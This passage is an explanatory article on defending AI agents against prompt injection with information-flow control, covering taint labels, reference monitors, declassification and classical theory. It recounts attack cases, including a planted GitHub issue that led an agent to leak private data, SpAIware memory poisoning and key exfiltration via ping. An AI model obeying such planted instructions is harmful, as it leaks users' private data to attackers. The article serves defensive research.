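# Who may clear untrusted data in an AI agent: enforcing taint and information-flow rules

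## Agents, untrusted data and the parts that must be trusted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, searching a mailbox or posting a comment. The rest of the program, ordinary software called the agent runtime, carries out those actions with the user's permissions and returns the results to the model. Much of the text an agent reads, such as web pages, incoming mail and bug reports, comes from strangers. Anyone who can write such text can plant instructions in it, and prompt injection occurs when the model follows them.

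One family of defences tracks the data and leaves the model unchanged. The runtime labels each piece of data with who could have influenced it and who may read it, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each action. This technique, called information-flow control, is decades older than language models. Without exceptions, labels only become more restrictive, so someone or something must be able to relax them. Whoever holds that power can undo the protection, so the value of the defence depends largely on who holds it.

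### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual agent loop. The runtime keeps a conversation history, which is a list of messages that each have a role. The system message (the system prompt) holds the developer's standing instructions, user messages hold the task, assistant messages hold the model's output, and tool messages hold the tools' results. On each turn, the runtime sends the model this history and a description of the available tools. The model produces either a final reply or a request to call a tool with given arguments. If the model requests a tool call, the runtime makes the call, appends the result to the history and queries the model again. The planner is the model together with the part of the loop that picks the next action.

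The model only emits tokens. Ordinary application code controls whether they are acted on, and can block an action before it happens. But before each query, the runtime flattens the whole history, including the roles, into one string, so Alex's instructions and a stranger's bug report reach the model through the same channel.

### Why data can steer the model

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text goes in, so the engine can never parse that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this solution does not work for language models. A database engine treats commands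 and data differently, but a language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. A job applicant may therefore get approved by hiding a line in a CV that tells the screening model to approve it.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation and introduced a test for it that needs no access to a model's internals. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), the models tested kept no usable separation, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced one. Later models resist single attempts better, but repeated attempts are more likely to succeed, and an attacker who can file one bug report can usually file many. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5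 (since superseded) in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Better models may lower those numbers, but *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives an argument that does not depend on them. It compares two runs in which the model sees exactly the same text and user request. In one, a colleague with the right to order the action wrote the document. In the other, an attacker without that right wrote it. A deterministic rule that uses only the text and the request must make the same decision in both runs, so it either allows the attacker's action or refuses the colleague's. To guarantee the right decision, a defence therefore has to record where data came from, because the text alone cannot establish who wrote it. The proof concerns guarantees under worst-case model behaviour and does not show how often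 such pairs occur in practice.

### The public issue

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes the company's prototypes, gives an example of an agent leaking private data. Alex works at a company called Contoso and has an agent that uses Alex's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The account has access to a private repository, contoso/core. Sofia, an outsider, files an issue (a public report or request) in one of Contoso's public repositories, asking for information from contoso/core to be added as a comment. Alex tells the agent to deal with the open issues. The agent reads Sofia's issue, treats her request as part of its task, opens the private repository and posts what it finds there in a public comment.

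It is based on a real demonstration. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a user asked a Claude 4 Opus agent only to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It found the planted issue, pulled private data into its history and opened a public pull request that revealed the names of private repositories and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The desktop application asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

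The tools in this attack worked as designed, and Alex, or the user in the demonstration, was authorized to make every call. Invariant Labs stress that GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching its server.

### A confused deputy

The pattern got its name in 1988, when Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true" story from a commercial timesharing company. A compiler had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing file. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters" because it carries authority from both its installation and whoever runs it, and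 that it had no way to specify which authority to use. He does not blame the user's request or the output code.

Alex's agent is such a deputy. It holds Alex's authority over contoso/core, and Sofia supplies the target. *Kairos* (2026) notes that an agent following injected instructions stays within the authority its sandbox grants, so isolation alone does not stop it. The comparison with Hardy's compiler is imperfect. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that the old ambiguity was over which principal (the person or program on whose behalf something acts) the deputy served. With an agent, the ambiguity is over what the principal intended. Alex did ask for the issues to be handled, and handling an issue often means doing roughly what its author asks.

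Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. This partly works for agents. If Alex gives the agent a capability for the public repository alone, Sofia's request fails. Invariant Labs' proposed rule of one repository per session has the same effect. But some tasks need both repositories, so the agent must hold both capabilities, and the model choosing between them has read Sofia's text. That is roughly why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix Hardy's compiler, but an agent's designer can only limit the effects of the model's confusion.

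"Capability" has a second meaning in this literature. In Hardy's sense, a capability for contoso/core would let its holder open the repository. CaMeL, a 2025 defence from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses the word for a tag that records where a value came from and who may read it, which is much closer to a label. The runtime uses the tag on a paragraph copied from contoso/core to determine who may receive the paragraph, but the tag itself grants no authority.

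### Labels, worked through on the example

A label has two parts, integrity and confidentiality. The integrity part records who could have influenced the data, in the simplest case as "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality part records who may read the data, either as "public" or "private" or as a list of readers. In both parts, higher means more restricted. Private ranks above public, and untrusted ranks above trusted because untrusted data may go to fewer places.

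When the agent combines data, the runtime combines the labels with an operation called the join, whose result is at least as restricted as each input. For labels that list people, Costa and colleagues express the join as set operations. The permitted readers of the result are the intersection of the inputs' readers, so if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. The possible writers are the union, so if those same groups could have written the two documents, all four people could have influenced the result.

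Taint is the label "untrusted" spreading by this rule to whatever derives from untrusted data. In a simple runtime the model's whole history, its context, carries one label:

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex asks the agent to handle the open issues | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The agent reads Sofia's issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
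| The agent reads a file in contoso/core | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| The model requests a public comment | untrusted, private | the runtime blocks the call |

The join is deliberately pessimistic. Sofia's issue may have had no effect on the model's request, but the runtime cannot inspect the model to check, so it treats the request as influenced by the issue. Less pessimistic ways of carrying labels through a model exist, but they add some complexity.

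The comment in the last row is a sink, a point where data takes effect or leaves the system. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for sinks. A consequential action may go ahead only if both the decision to act and its arguments are trusted. Data may go out through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. Sofia's comment fails both rules. The second rule would have stopped her from getting the private file, but not from steering the agent. It is also useful when nobody is attacking. Microsoft describes an agent that answers Alex's mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has written to ask about them. A reply based on both messages may be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own.

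Sinks are easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven real attacks, including one on the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. An injected instruction made the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

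Suppose contoso/core contains a private paragraph explaining a bug, and Alex decides that the public may see it. Changing its label from private to public is called declassification. Endorsement is the corresponding change for integrity: Alex reads an issue, finds an honest bug report and marks it as trusted, so that the agent may act on it. Both changes are called downgrading. The term can be confusing, because endorsement raises the integrity of data while moving its label down the order, towards fewer restrictions. A sound runtime must also take into account the circumstances of a downgrade. Under the classical rule of robust declassification, an attacker must not be able to influence whether secrets are released or which ones.

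### What has to be trusted

All of this assumes that something reliable does the checking. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, worked out what "reliable" should mean for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even if some of them wrote hostile programs. The answer was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempted access with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

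- It must be tamperproof, since a mechanism that a user can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson found that a Honeywell operating system of the day, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, failed the last requirement. A language model fails it far more badly, because nobody can test one exhaustively and its behaviour depends on the text the monitor is supposed to guard against. This is the strongest reason for keeping the model out of the decision to allow an action, though it can still help to refuse one. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime design, lets model-based classifiers veto an action or escalate it for review, but never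 approve it.

The monitor is one part of the *trusted computing base (TCB)*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the TCB as all the hardware and software protection mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy. A part is "trusted" if the security guarantee fails when that part fails, so designers want as few trusted parts as possible. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor in the TCB. If the runtime uses labels, the labels and the code that carries them belong there too. The paper leaves the model out and treats it as a possible attacker of the TCB, as an operating system treats a hostile process. On this view, the system has done its job if the monitor blocks the comment, even if the model was fooled.

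Researchers disagree about whether the model must be trusted. Costa and colleagues list it among the trusted parts of the configuration, along with the system prompt and the tool descriptions. They mean that nobody has sabotaged the model, and they still label its output by what it has read. When everything in the context is trusted, their first rule lets the model take consequential actions, and no label will catch the mistake if it misreads Alex. They acknowledge that models make such errors. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt instead assume that the model could behave in any way, and they limit every action to what all the people who influenced it are allowed to do. That helps against a bad model, but when two actions are permitted, it doesn't ensure that the model picks the one Alex wanted.

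The table gives the usual standing of each part. A quarantined model is a second model that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

| Part | Role | Usual standing | How the trust can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the task | Trusted | Alex pastes in text that an attacker wrote |
| System prompt | Holds the developer's instructions | Trusted as a source | The model may not follow it |
| Planner | Picks the next action | Its choices are at most as trusted as its context | Sofia's issue steers it |
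| Quarantined model | Extracts or summarises untrusted text | Untrusted; its output keeps the label of its input | Its summary repeats the attacker's words |
| Tools | Fetch data and act | Results are as trusted as their source; code that assigns or enforces labels is in the trusted base | A tool puts the wrong label on a result |
| Policy engine | Checks labels, then allows, blocks or asks | Trusted | Its policy is wrong or too loose |
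| Memory | Keeps notes between sessions | Untrusted | The runtime takes a planted note for the user's own wish |

The entry for memory is based on an attack called SpAIware, in which a malicious document or website got ChatGPT's macOS application to store instructions in its "Memories" feature. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible image. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes this as tampering with the trusted base, because the memory store was presumably treated as a reliable record of the user's preferences.

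Narisetty and colleagues worry more about the entry for the user. Every labelling scheme depends on whatever assigns the first label, and if that label is wrong, the runtime will propagate the error. The table also omits the operator, who deploys the monitor and writes its policy. *Kairos* only assumes that the attacker cannot reach the operator or the user.

### Why labels have to come down, and why the model cannot lower them

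Alex's agent reads public issues and replies to them. Every issue comes from outside, so the first one it opens taints the context. If posting a comment counts as a consequential action, the strict rule then stops the agent from posting even a thank-you. Microsoft's looser policy blocks public posts only when the context is both untrusted and private, so the agent can read and answer public issues. But once it opens the private contoso/core repository to find the cause of a bug, it can no longer post any reply to the person who reported the bug, however harmless.

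Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it to see how much a better arrangement of agents could help. They spread a task's tool calls across several agents, let some calls introduce a high-sensitivity label, and applied the join whenever context passed between agents. Nothing could lower a label. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced the high-sensitivity label or ran under it.

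The arrangement of the agents did affect how much usefulness was lost. With five agents and a task of twenty calls, four of them sensitive, routing everything through a central agent reduced usefulness by about 5 percentage points more than an ideal layout, in which agents that needed each other's results spoke directly. A ring reduced it by about 3 points more than the ideal. Keeping the sensitive tools together on a few agents also helped. Even the ideal layout lost some usefulness, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss. The simulation ran no language model, and a policy would not always block a call made under a high label, so the figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The direction is hardly in doubt, because nothing in such a system lowers a label.

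Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe two extremes. A defence that refuses everything is perfectly safe but completes no tasks, while one that allows everything the user's permissions cover lets both tasks and attacks succeed. Downgrading lets a labelled system operate between these extremes. The model is the obvious candidate to do it, because it has read the data and can judge whether a paragraph is harmless.

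But the model has also read Sofia's issue. If it has a tool that marks data as public, Sofia can add a sentence asking it to mark the file as public before posting it. A model that followed the first request would probably follow this one too. The private label would then protect the file only if the model resisted prompt injection, and the labels were supposed to make that resistance unnecessary. So the power to downgrade labels has to belong to a person or a piece of code that Sofia's text cannot steer, and that still has enough information about the task to use that power well.

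## The classical rules for who may lower a label

Computer scientists were working on who may lower a label in the 1970s, when the untrusted party was an ordinary program on a shared computer. The first systems gave this power to a security officer. Later systems gave it to the owners of the data or to particular processes. Theorists then studied what other conditions are needed to stop an attacker from exploiting someone else's power to lower a label.

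### Denning, Biba and the password checker

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes a system by its storage objects, the processes that move information between them, a set of security classes (later called labels), an operator that combines two classes, and a relation that lists which classes may flow into which. Information flows from *a* to *b* whenever the value of *a* affects the value of *b*. The system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation does not allow.

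Denning derives from a few assumptions that the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound (the join) and a greatest lower bound. For the rules to be consistent, the flow relation must be transitive, because if a program may copy *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, a ban on copying *a* straight into *c* achieves nothing. And if *a* and *b* may each flow into *c*'s class, a program can copy both there and multiply the copies, so the rules must let the combination flow there too. Combined data therefore gets the join of its inputs' classes. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a class can be a subset of those three words and the join is the union, so a summary of a medical and a financial record may go only to places marked for both. The lattice also makes checking easier, because a sequence of secure operations is itself secure and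 a checker can look at one operation at a time.

Information can flow from one variable to another without being copied. Suppose *b* starts at 1 and a program runs "if *a* = 0 then set *b* to 0". Anyone who reads *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that Denning discusses, handled it by labelling the program counter, which tracks the program's current position. Inside a branch that depends on *a*, the counter carries *a*'s label, and the machine joins that label to whatever the branch writes. The counter's label also matters for downgrading, because an attacker who controls a branch can control whether a release happens.

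Biba's integrity rules, from the same decade, deal with sabotage instead of disclosure. Under the strict rule, a process may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. A looser rule, the low-water mark, lets a process read anything, but its integrity then falls to that of the lowest-integrity data it has read. Biba saw that a single read of low-integrity data can leave a process unable to write to files it needs for its job, and only a restart restores that right.

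The usual formal goal for such systems is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. For confidentiality, it means that secret inputs must not affect public outputs, and for integrity, that untrusted inputs must not affect trusted outputs.

A password checker cannot meet this goal. If the stored password is "heron", the guess "heron" succeeds, but if it is "otter", the same guess fails. The public result depends on the secret, and even a failed guess rules out one password. The integrity half fails as well, since a stranger's guess decides whether the system lets the stranger in. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, note that most implementations therefore add some way to downgrade, and that they lose noninterference when they do. Those implementations need a weaker guarantee in its place.

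### Giving the power to the owner

A single security officer works better for an army than for a group of people who don't trust one another. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) presents the decentralized label model, designed to let users share data with code they distrust, such as a downloaded applet, and still control where the code sends it. The model divides a label into parts that each have an owner.

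In the label {Alice: Carol, Dan; Bob: Carol}, Alice permits Carol and Dan to read the data, while Bob permits only Carol. A reader needs every owner's permission, so only Carol may read it. Code that runs with Bob's authority can add Dan to Bob's list or remove Bob's part, and either change lets Dan read the data because Alice already permits him to. The same code cannot change Alice's part, so Bob can't release Alice's data by mixing it with his own.

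Jif, a programming language based on Java, implements this model in its compiler. It can confine the authority to declassify to particular functions, so faulty code elsewhere in the program cannot declassify data. The drawback is that developers have to rewrite existing programs in Jif.

### Making it a privilege that a process holds

Three research systems moved decentralized control into the operating system. Asbestos and HiStar were new operating systems. Flume added a reference monitor to Linux and OpenBSD so that existing programs could run under label rules with few changes (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, 2007).

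Flume builds its labels from tags, which are tokens with no fixed meaning. Bob might use a tag *b* for his private data, for example. Each process *p* has a secrecy label S<sub>p</sub>, the set of tags on private data that it may have seen. It also has an integrity label I<sub>p</sub>, the set of tags that mark everything it has read as endorsed. A process with a larger integrity label may read from fewer sources but write to more places. Each tag *t* has two capabilities, in Hardy's sense of a token that carries a right: *t*+ lets a process add *t* to its labels, and *t*− lets it remove *t*. For secrecy, *t*− is the power to declassify, while for integrity, *t*+ is the power to endorse.

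Only the process itself can request a change to its label. A change from L to L′ is safe if the process holds *t*+ for every tag in L′ − L and *t*− for every tag in L − L′. An ordinary process *p* may send a message to *q* only if S<sub>p</sub> ⊆ S<sub>q</sub> and I<sub>q</sub> ⊆ I<sub>p</sub>. Flume treats the network and the terminal as processes whose labels are always empty.

Suppose Bob has downloaded a text editor that may secretly post his files to a website. He can use it without reading its code:

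1. A process that Bob trusts creates the tag *b* and receives both *b*+ and *b*−. It makes *b*+ available to every process and keeps *b*− for itself and its delegates, one of which is Bob's shell.
2. The shell starts the editor with the secrecy label {*b*} and without *b*−.
3. The editor opens Bob's private file, which also has the label {*b*}. Flume permits this because {*b*} ⊆ {*b*}.
4. The editor tries to send the text to a website. The network's label is empty and {*b*} is not a subset of the empty set, so Flume blocks the transfer.
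5. The editor asks to drop *b* from its label. That needs *b*−, which it does not have, so Flume refuses.
6. The editor passes the text to the shell through a pipe. The shell holds *b*− and can show the text on Bob's terminal.

The editor can take on the restriction but cannot lift it, whereas the shell can. Bob now has to trust the shell, which is much less to check than every editor he might download.

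The scheme also works when two people's secrets mix. To find a meeting time, Bob starts a process that has the label {*a*, *b*} and holds *b*− but not *a*−. It reads Alice's calendar and his own, removes *b*, and writes possible times to a file labelled {*a*}. Only Alice can release that file, even though Bob's process wrote it, because the file contains information from her calendar.

For integrity, Flume restricts who may add a tag instead of who may remove it. Charlie wants to edit the script that controls which programs start with full privileges, but he fears that one of the editors on his machine is corrupt. A certifier process creates a tag *v*, keeps *v*+ and gives everyone *v*−. It starts Charlie's editor with *v* in its integrity label but without *v*+. The editor can then read only files that carry *v*, including its own libraries, and it cannot add *v* to anything that lacks it.

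Krohn and colleagues tried Flume on MoinMoin, a wiki of 91,000 lines of Python. They moved its access rules into a security module of about a thousand lines, so bugs elsewhere in the wiki or in its plug-ins could no longer break those rules. The change closed at least three security holes. The wiki ran 43% slower when reading and 34% slower when writing. The underlying Linux system remained part of the trusted computing base.

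### A leak through rising labels

Asbestos, by contrast, raised labels automatically. When a process received a message with a secret tag, the kernel (the core of the operating system) added the tag to the process's label. Such "floating" labels are convenient, and programming libraries such as LIO still use a form of them. But Krohn and Tromer show in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* that Asbestos's version let processes leak secrets quickly.

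In their example, a process with a secret tag wants to pass the bits 01 to a receiver with no tag. The receiver starts two untagged helpers. The sender messages the first helper, because the first bit is 0, but not the second, because the second bit is 1. The kernel tags the first helper, which can no longer write to the receiver without tagging it too, so it sends nothing. After an agreed time, the second helper, which is still untagged, reports a 1. The receiver interprets the missing report from the first helper as a 0 and now has the whole secret without being tagged. On Asbestos, where starting helpers took few resources, this could leak kilobits per second.

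HiStar and Flume avoid this by making processes request label changes. Each helper must decide whether to take the tag before it can receive the message, so its choice cannot depend on the secret bit. For the same reason, Flume drops forbidden messages without telling the sender. Krohn and Tromer prove that a model of Flume satisfies a form of noninterference that allows some processes to have the privilege to declassify. The proof does not establish that Flume's code follows the model, and it does not cover channels through the processor, memory and disk.

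### What, who, where and when

A capability such as *b*− settles who may release data, and a release raises other questions too. A survey by Sabelfeld and Sands, which Askarov and Myers (2011) cite in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, sorts the work on declassification by four of them:

- **What** does the program release? A password checker should release one yes or no, and never the password.
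- **Who** controls the release? The decentralized label model and Flume's capabilities are mainly answers to this.
- **Where** in the system does it happen? Jif can tie it to certain functions, while Flume gives the privilege to a whole process. Flume does make a process mark the channels through which it means to declassify, which prevents some accidents.
- **When** may it happen? A company may want to keep its results secret until a set hour.

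Bob's shell is the right holder of *b*−, but Krohn and colleagues warn that his data is at risk if the editor can coerce a process that holds *b*−. If the shell published any file whose name the editor sent it, each transfer would satisfy Flume's rules because the shell has the privilege, but the editor would in effect choose what to publish. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. A rule about who may lower a label therefore has to cover everyone who can influence the release, as well as whoever performs it.

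### Robust declassification

In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification, a condition that bars attackers from influencing whether secrets are released or which ones. An attacker may still benefit from a release that the program was going to make anyway. As Cecchetti and colleagues explain the condition, if one attack fails to reveal a secret, no other attack may reveal it.

To test this, one has to compare four runs. Take two possible secrets, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, and two possible attacks, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>. Write T(s, a) for everything the attacker can observe in the run with secret s and attack a, and ≈ for "looks the same to the attacker". The condition, for every choice of secrets and attacks, is:

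T(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) ≈ T(s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) implies T(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>) ≈ T(s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>)

Two runs of a program are enough to test noninterference, but testing robust declassification takes more. The tester has to vary the secret to see what the program releases, and also vary the attack to see whether the attacker has any control over that release.

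Askarov and Myers give an example that fails. A service holds an old figure and a new one, and must keep the new one secret until a certain time. It compares the time on each request with the embargo time and releases the new figure if the request is late enough. The requester, however, supplies the time on the request. Suppose that it is 09:00, the embargo ends at noon, the old figure is 3, and the new one is either 5 or 8:

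| Time the requester claims | Reply if the new figure is 5 | Reply if the new figure is 8 | Can the requester tell which it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 13:00 | 5 | 8 | Yes |

The first attack reveals nothing and the second reveals the secret, so the program violates the condition. To fix this, the program can read the time from a clock that the requester can't set. The reply is then 3 at 09:00 and the new figure after noon, whatever the requester claims. The repaired program satisfies the condition, even though it eventually releases the secret.

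A compiler can enforce the condition without running the program by allowing declassification only where both the data and the program counter are trusted. In the faulty service, the branch depends on the requester's time, so the program counter is untrusted at the point of declassification and the compiler rejects the code.

The four-run condition needs one adjustment. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a program that uses a secret bit to pick one of two values supplied by the attacker and then publishes that value. The attacker learns the bit by supplying two different values, but learns nothing by supplying the same value twice. Because these two attacks have different results, the program fails the test, even though the attacker did not influence what the program released or when. Cecchetti and colleagues call the second attack "inept" and exclude such inputs from the comparison.

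Robust declassification also does not address whether a release is wise. A program that prints every password to everyone satisfies it, because no attack can then reveal more than any other. What to release still has to be decided separately.

### Why endorsement complicates it

The repaired service ignores the requester's time. Suppose its operator wants to let requesters ask for the figures as they stood at any past moment. The service checks that the claimed time is in the past, endorses it, and then compares it with the embargo. Askarov and Myers consider this a reasonable policy. At 13:00, a requester who claims 10:00 gets the old figure, and one who claims 12:30 gets the new one. The attacker's input now determines whether the secret is released, so the program fails the four-run test even though it does what its operator wanted.

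Endorsement is hard to avoid. The password checker needs it at every login, because a stranger supplies the guess and the guess affects what the checker releases. But Cecchetti and colleagues can prove plain robust declassification only for programs that never endorse anything. An earlier fix, qualified robustness, treated an endorsed value as if it could turn out to be anything, which Askarov and Myers find somewhat ad hoc. They instead track the attacker's knowledge, which is the set of starting states consistent with everything the attacker has seen. A smaller set means the attacker knows more. They define robustness as a limit on how much attacks can affect that knowledge, and treat each endorsement as explicitly giving the attacker some control.

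This makes the effect of an endorsement precise, but the programmer can still endorse the wrong thing. Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate this with a password checker that earlier type systems accept. It labels the guess as untrusted and, as a precaution, secret. It endorses the guess, compares it with the stored password, and declassifies the result. Because the type system allows secret data to flow into a secret variable, other code in the program can pass in the stored password itself as the guess. The checker then endorses the password as though the person logging in had typed it, finds that it matches, and lets in someone who does not know it.

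Their sealed-bid auction fails in the same way. Alice sends her bid to an auctioneer under a label that lets nobody read it until both bidders agree. Bob cannot read the bid, but he can submit the expression "Alice's bid plus one" under the same secrecy label. The auctioneer endorses both bids and then opens them, and Bob wins. Robust declassification allows this because both bids were trusted by the time the auctioneer released them.

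### Nonmalleable information flow

In both examples the program endorsed data that its supposed author could not have read. Cecchetti and colleagues forbid this with a rule called transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if everyone who could have written it could also read it. Formally, it is the robust declassification test with secrets and attacks exchanged, so a secret must not be able to influence what the program endorses or whether it endorses anything.

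The repaired password checker labels the guess as untrusted but readable by the guesser. The stored password can no longer flow into that variable, because the guesser could then read it. The variable can hold only what the guesser could have known, so endorsing it is safe. Comparing the endorsed guess with the password produces a secret, trusted result, which the checker may then declassify. The auction can be fixed by labeling each bid as its bidder's secret. "Alice's bid plus one" then keeps Alice's secrecy label and cannot be accepted as Bob's bid.

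Nonmalleable information flow combines the two rules. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn an encrypted value into an encryption of a related value without reading it, much as Bob did. An endorsed guess is supposed to affect the login result, so the combined condition cannot ban all influence from earlier downgrades. At each release, it compares only attacks that have led to the same trusted values up to that point. For example, two attackers who end up submitting the same guess must get the same result.

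With just two levels of secrecy and two of integrity, the effect on the programmer is easy to state:

| Data | May the program declassify it? | May the program endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and trusted | Yes | Already trusted |
| Public and untrusted | Already public | Yes |
| Secret and untrusted | No | No |

Even the two permitted downgrades must happen at a point the program reached without depending on secret or untrusted data. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program their type system accepts meets the combined condition. The last row is the most restrictive, because data that is both secret and open to an attacker's influence must stay that way, whatever privileges the code holds.

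### Later refinements

Most of these models assume that trust relationships are fixed, or that a trusted administrator makes any changes. In practice, programs grant authority as they run, and an attacker can try to influence those grants. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2021) puts grants of authority under the same flow rules as other data. It guarantees full noninterference for code in a low-integrity context, so attackers cannot use that code to subvert the authorization mechanism. More trusted code gets robust declassification. Authorization can also leak information. If Alice gives her friends a token that opens a photo on someone else's server, each friend who uses it reveals the friendship to the company that runs the server.

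*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) deals with programs that leak secrets by getting stuck. For example, a phone app may receive the user's exact location but be allowed to send only the general region to its server. Malicious code in the app could loop forever whenever the user is at a particular address, and the missing request could reveal the location to the server. Many type systems ignore this channel, and those that close it completely tend to forbid ordinary loops that depend on a secret. Cecchetti applies the nonmalleable rules to whether a program makes progress. The app may hang because the phone has a poor signal, which leaks a little by accident, but a type checker rejects code that lets an attacker decide when it hangs. A procedure also finds where a program needs exceptions that allow such accidental leaks, and adds as few as possible so that a programmer can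 review them. Cecchetti checked all the proofs by computer, including what appear to be the first machine-checked proofs about robust declassification and nonmalleable flow.

In *The Duality of Information Flow*, Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026) dispute the assumption that downgrading has to weaken noninterference. Their type system has one marker for what a computation depends on and another for what it must never depend on. For example, a function that runs a neural network can be marked as unusable in any computation that involves untrusted input. Downgrading uses a feature that programmers already use to hide the internals of a module. The code that defines a tag has access to what the tag stands for, while the rest of the program has only an opaque name and must treat it as a restriction. The power to downgrade therefore stays with the code that created the tag, roughly as in Flume.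 Robustness becomes a property of two runs instead of four, and Gouni and colleagues have checked their results in the proof assistant Lean.

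## Attaching labels to data and carrying them through a language model

A runtime cannot track data through a language model the way a compiler can track it through the lines of a program, or a monitor such as Flume can track it through every message between processes. The model's output may depend on any part of its context, so the runtime has to label that output without knowing which inputs shaped it. Any rule for doing so requires correct labels on the inputs.

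### Who assigns the first label

In FIDES, the agent system that Costa and colleagues built, the system message and the user's message start as trusted and public unless the developer picks another label. Everything else gets its label when a tool brings it in, and the source often already has the information needed to choose that label. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) cite mail servers that mark messages from outside the company and document stores that keep a sensitivity class for each file, in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. For an email, FIDES treats the sender and the recipients as the permitted readers. Other people may have received the message since, but that only makes the label stricter than necessary.

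Microsoft's prototypes can get labels from the server that returns the data. GitHub's server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This treats everyone who can write to a private repository as trustworthy, so a stranger's bug report becomes trusted once an employee pastes it there. If a server attaches no labels, a gateway can run a short function for each tool that computes the result's label from the arguments' labels. If there is no such function, the runtime can use hints that tool authors publish. It assumes every argument may flow into the result, marks results as untrusted if the tool reaches the open internet, and marks them as private if the tool needs a login. Whoever writes the function or hint becomes part of the trusted computing base, because an error in either can cause a stranger's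 text to be labeled as trusted.

Some sources will still have no label. Siddiqui and colleagues give them the most restrictive one, which makes a document of unknown origin both untrusted and secret. *Kairos*, which monitors an agent from outside, also treats undeclared content as untrusted, but as public. The stricter default seems better for confidentiality because, if an administrator forgets to declare a source, it may block a harmless message, while the looser default may leak a secret. The drawback of the stricter default is that every new tool makes the agent's context private until somebody labels that tool properly.

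Costa and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their own tests, which use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a deployed runtime has no such list of attacks. They also mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it, and warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. This approach would let a model that reads the attacker's text endorse data.

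### The planning loop with labels

FIDES separates the planner, which picks the next step, from a loop of ordinary code that carries the step out. The loop handles the labels. Write ⊔ for the join, and suppose that the agent keeps its whole history in one context. A turn then goes as follows:

1. A labelled message arrives, either from the user or from a tool. The planner appends it to the history and raises the history's label to *history ⊔ message*.
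2. The loop queries the model with the history and the list of tools. It labels the response *history ⊔ tool list*. The tool list is normally trusted and public, so the response gets the history's label.
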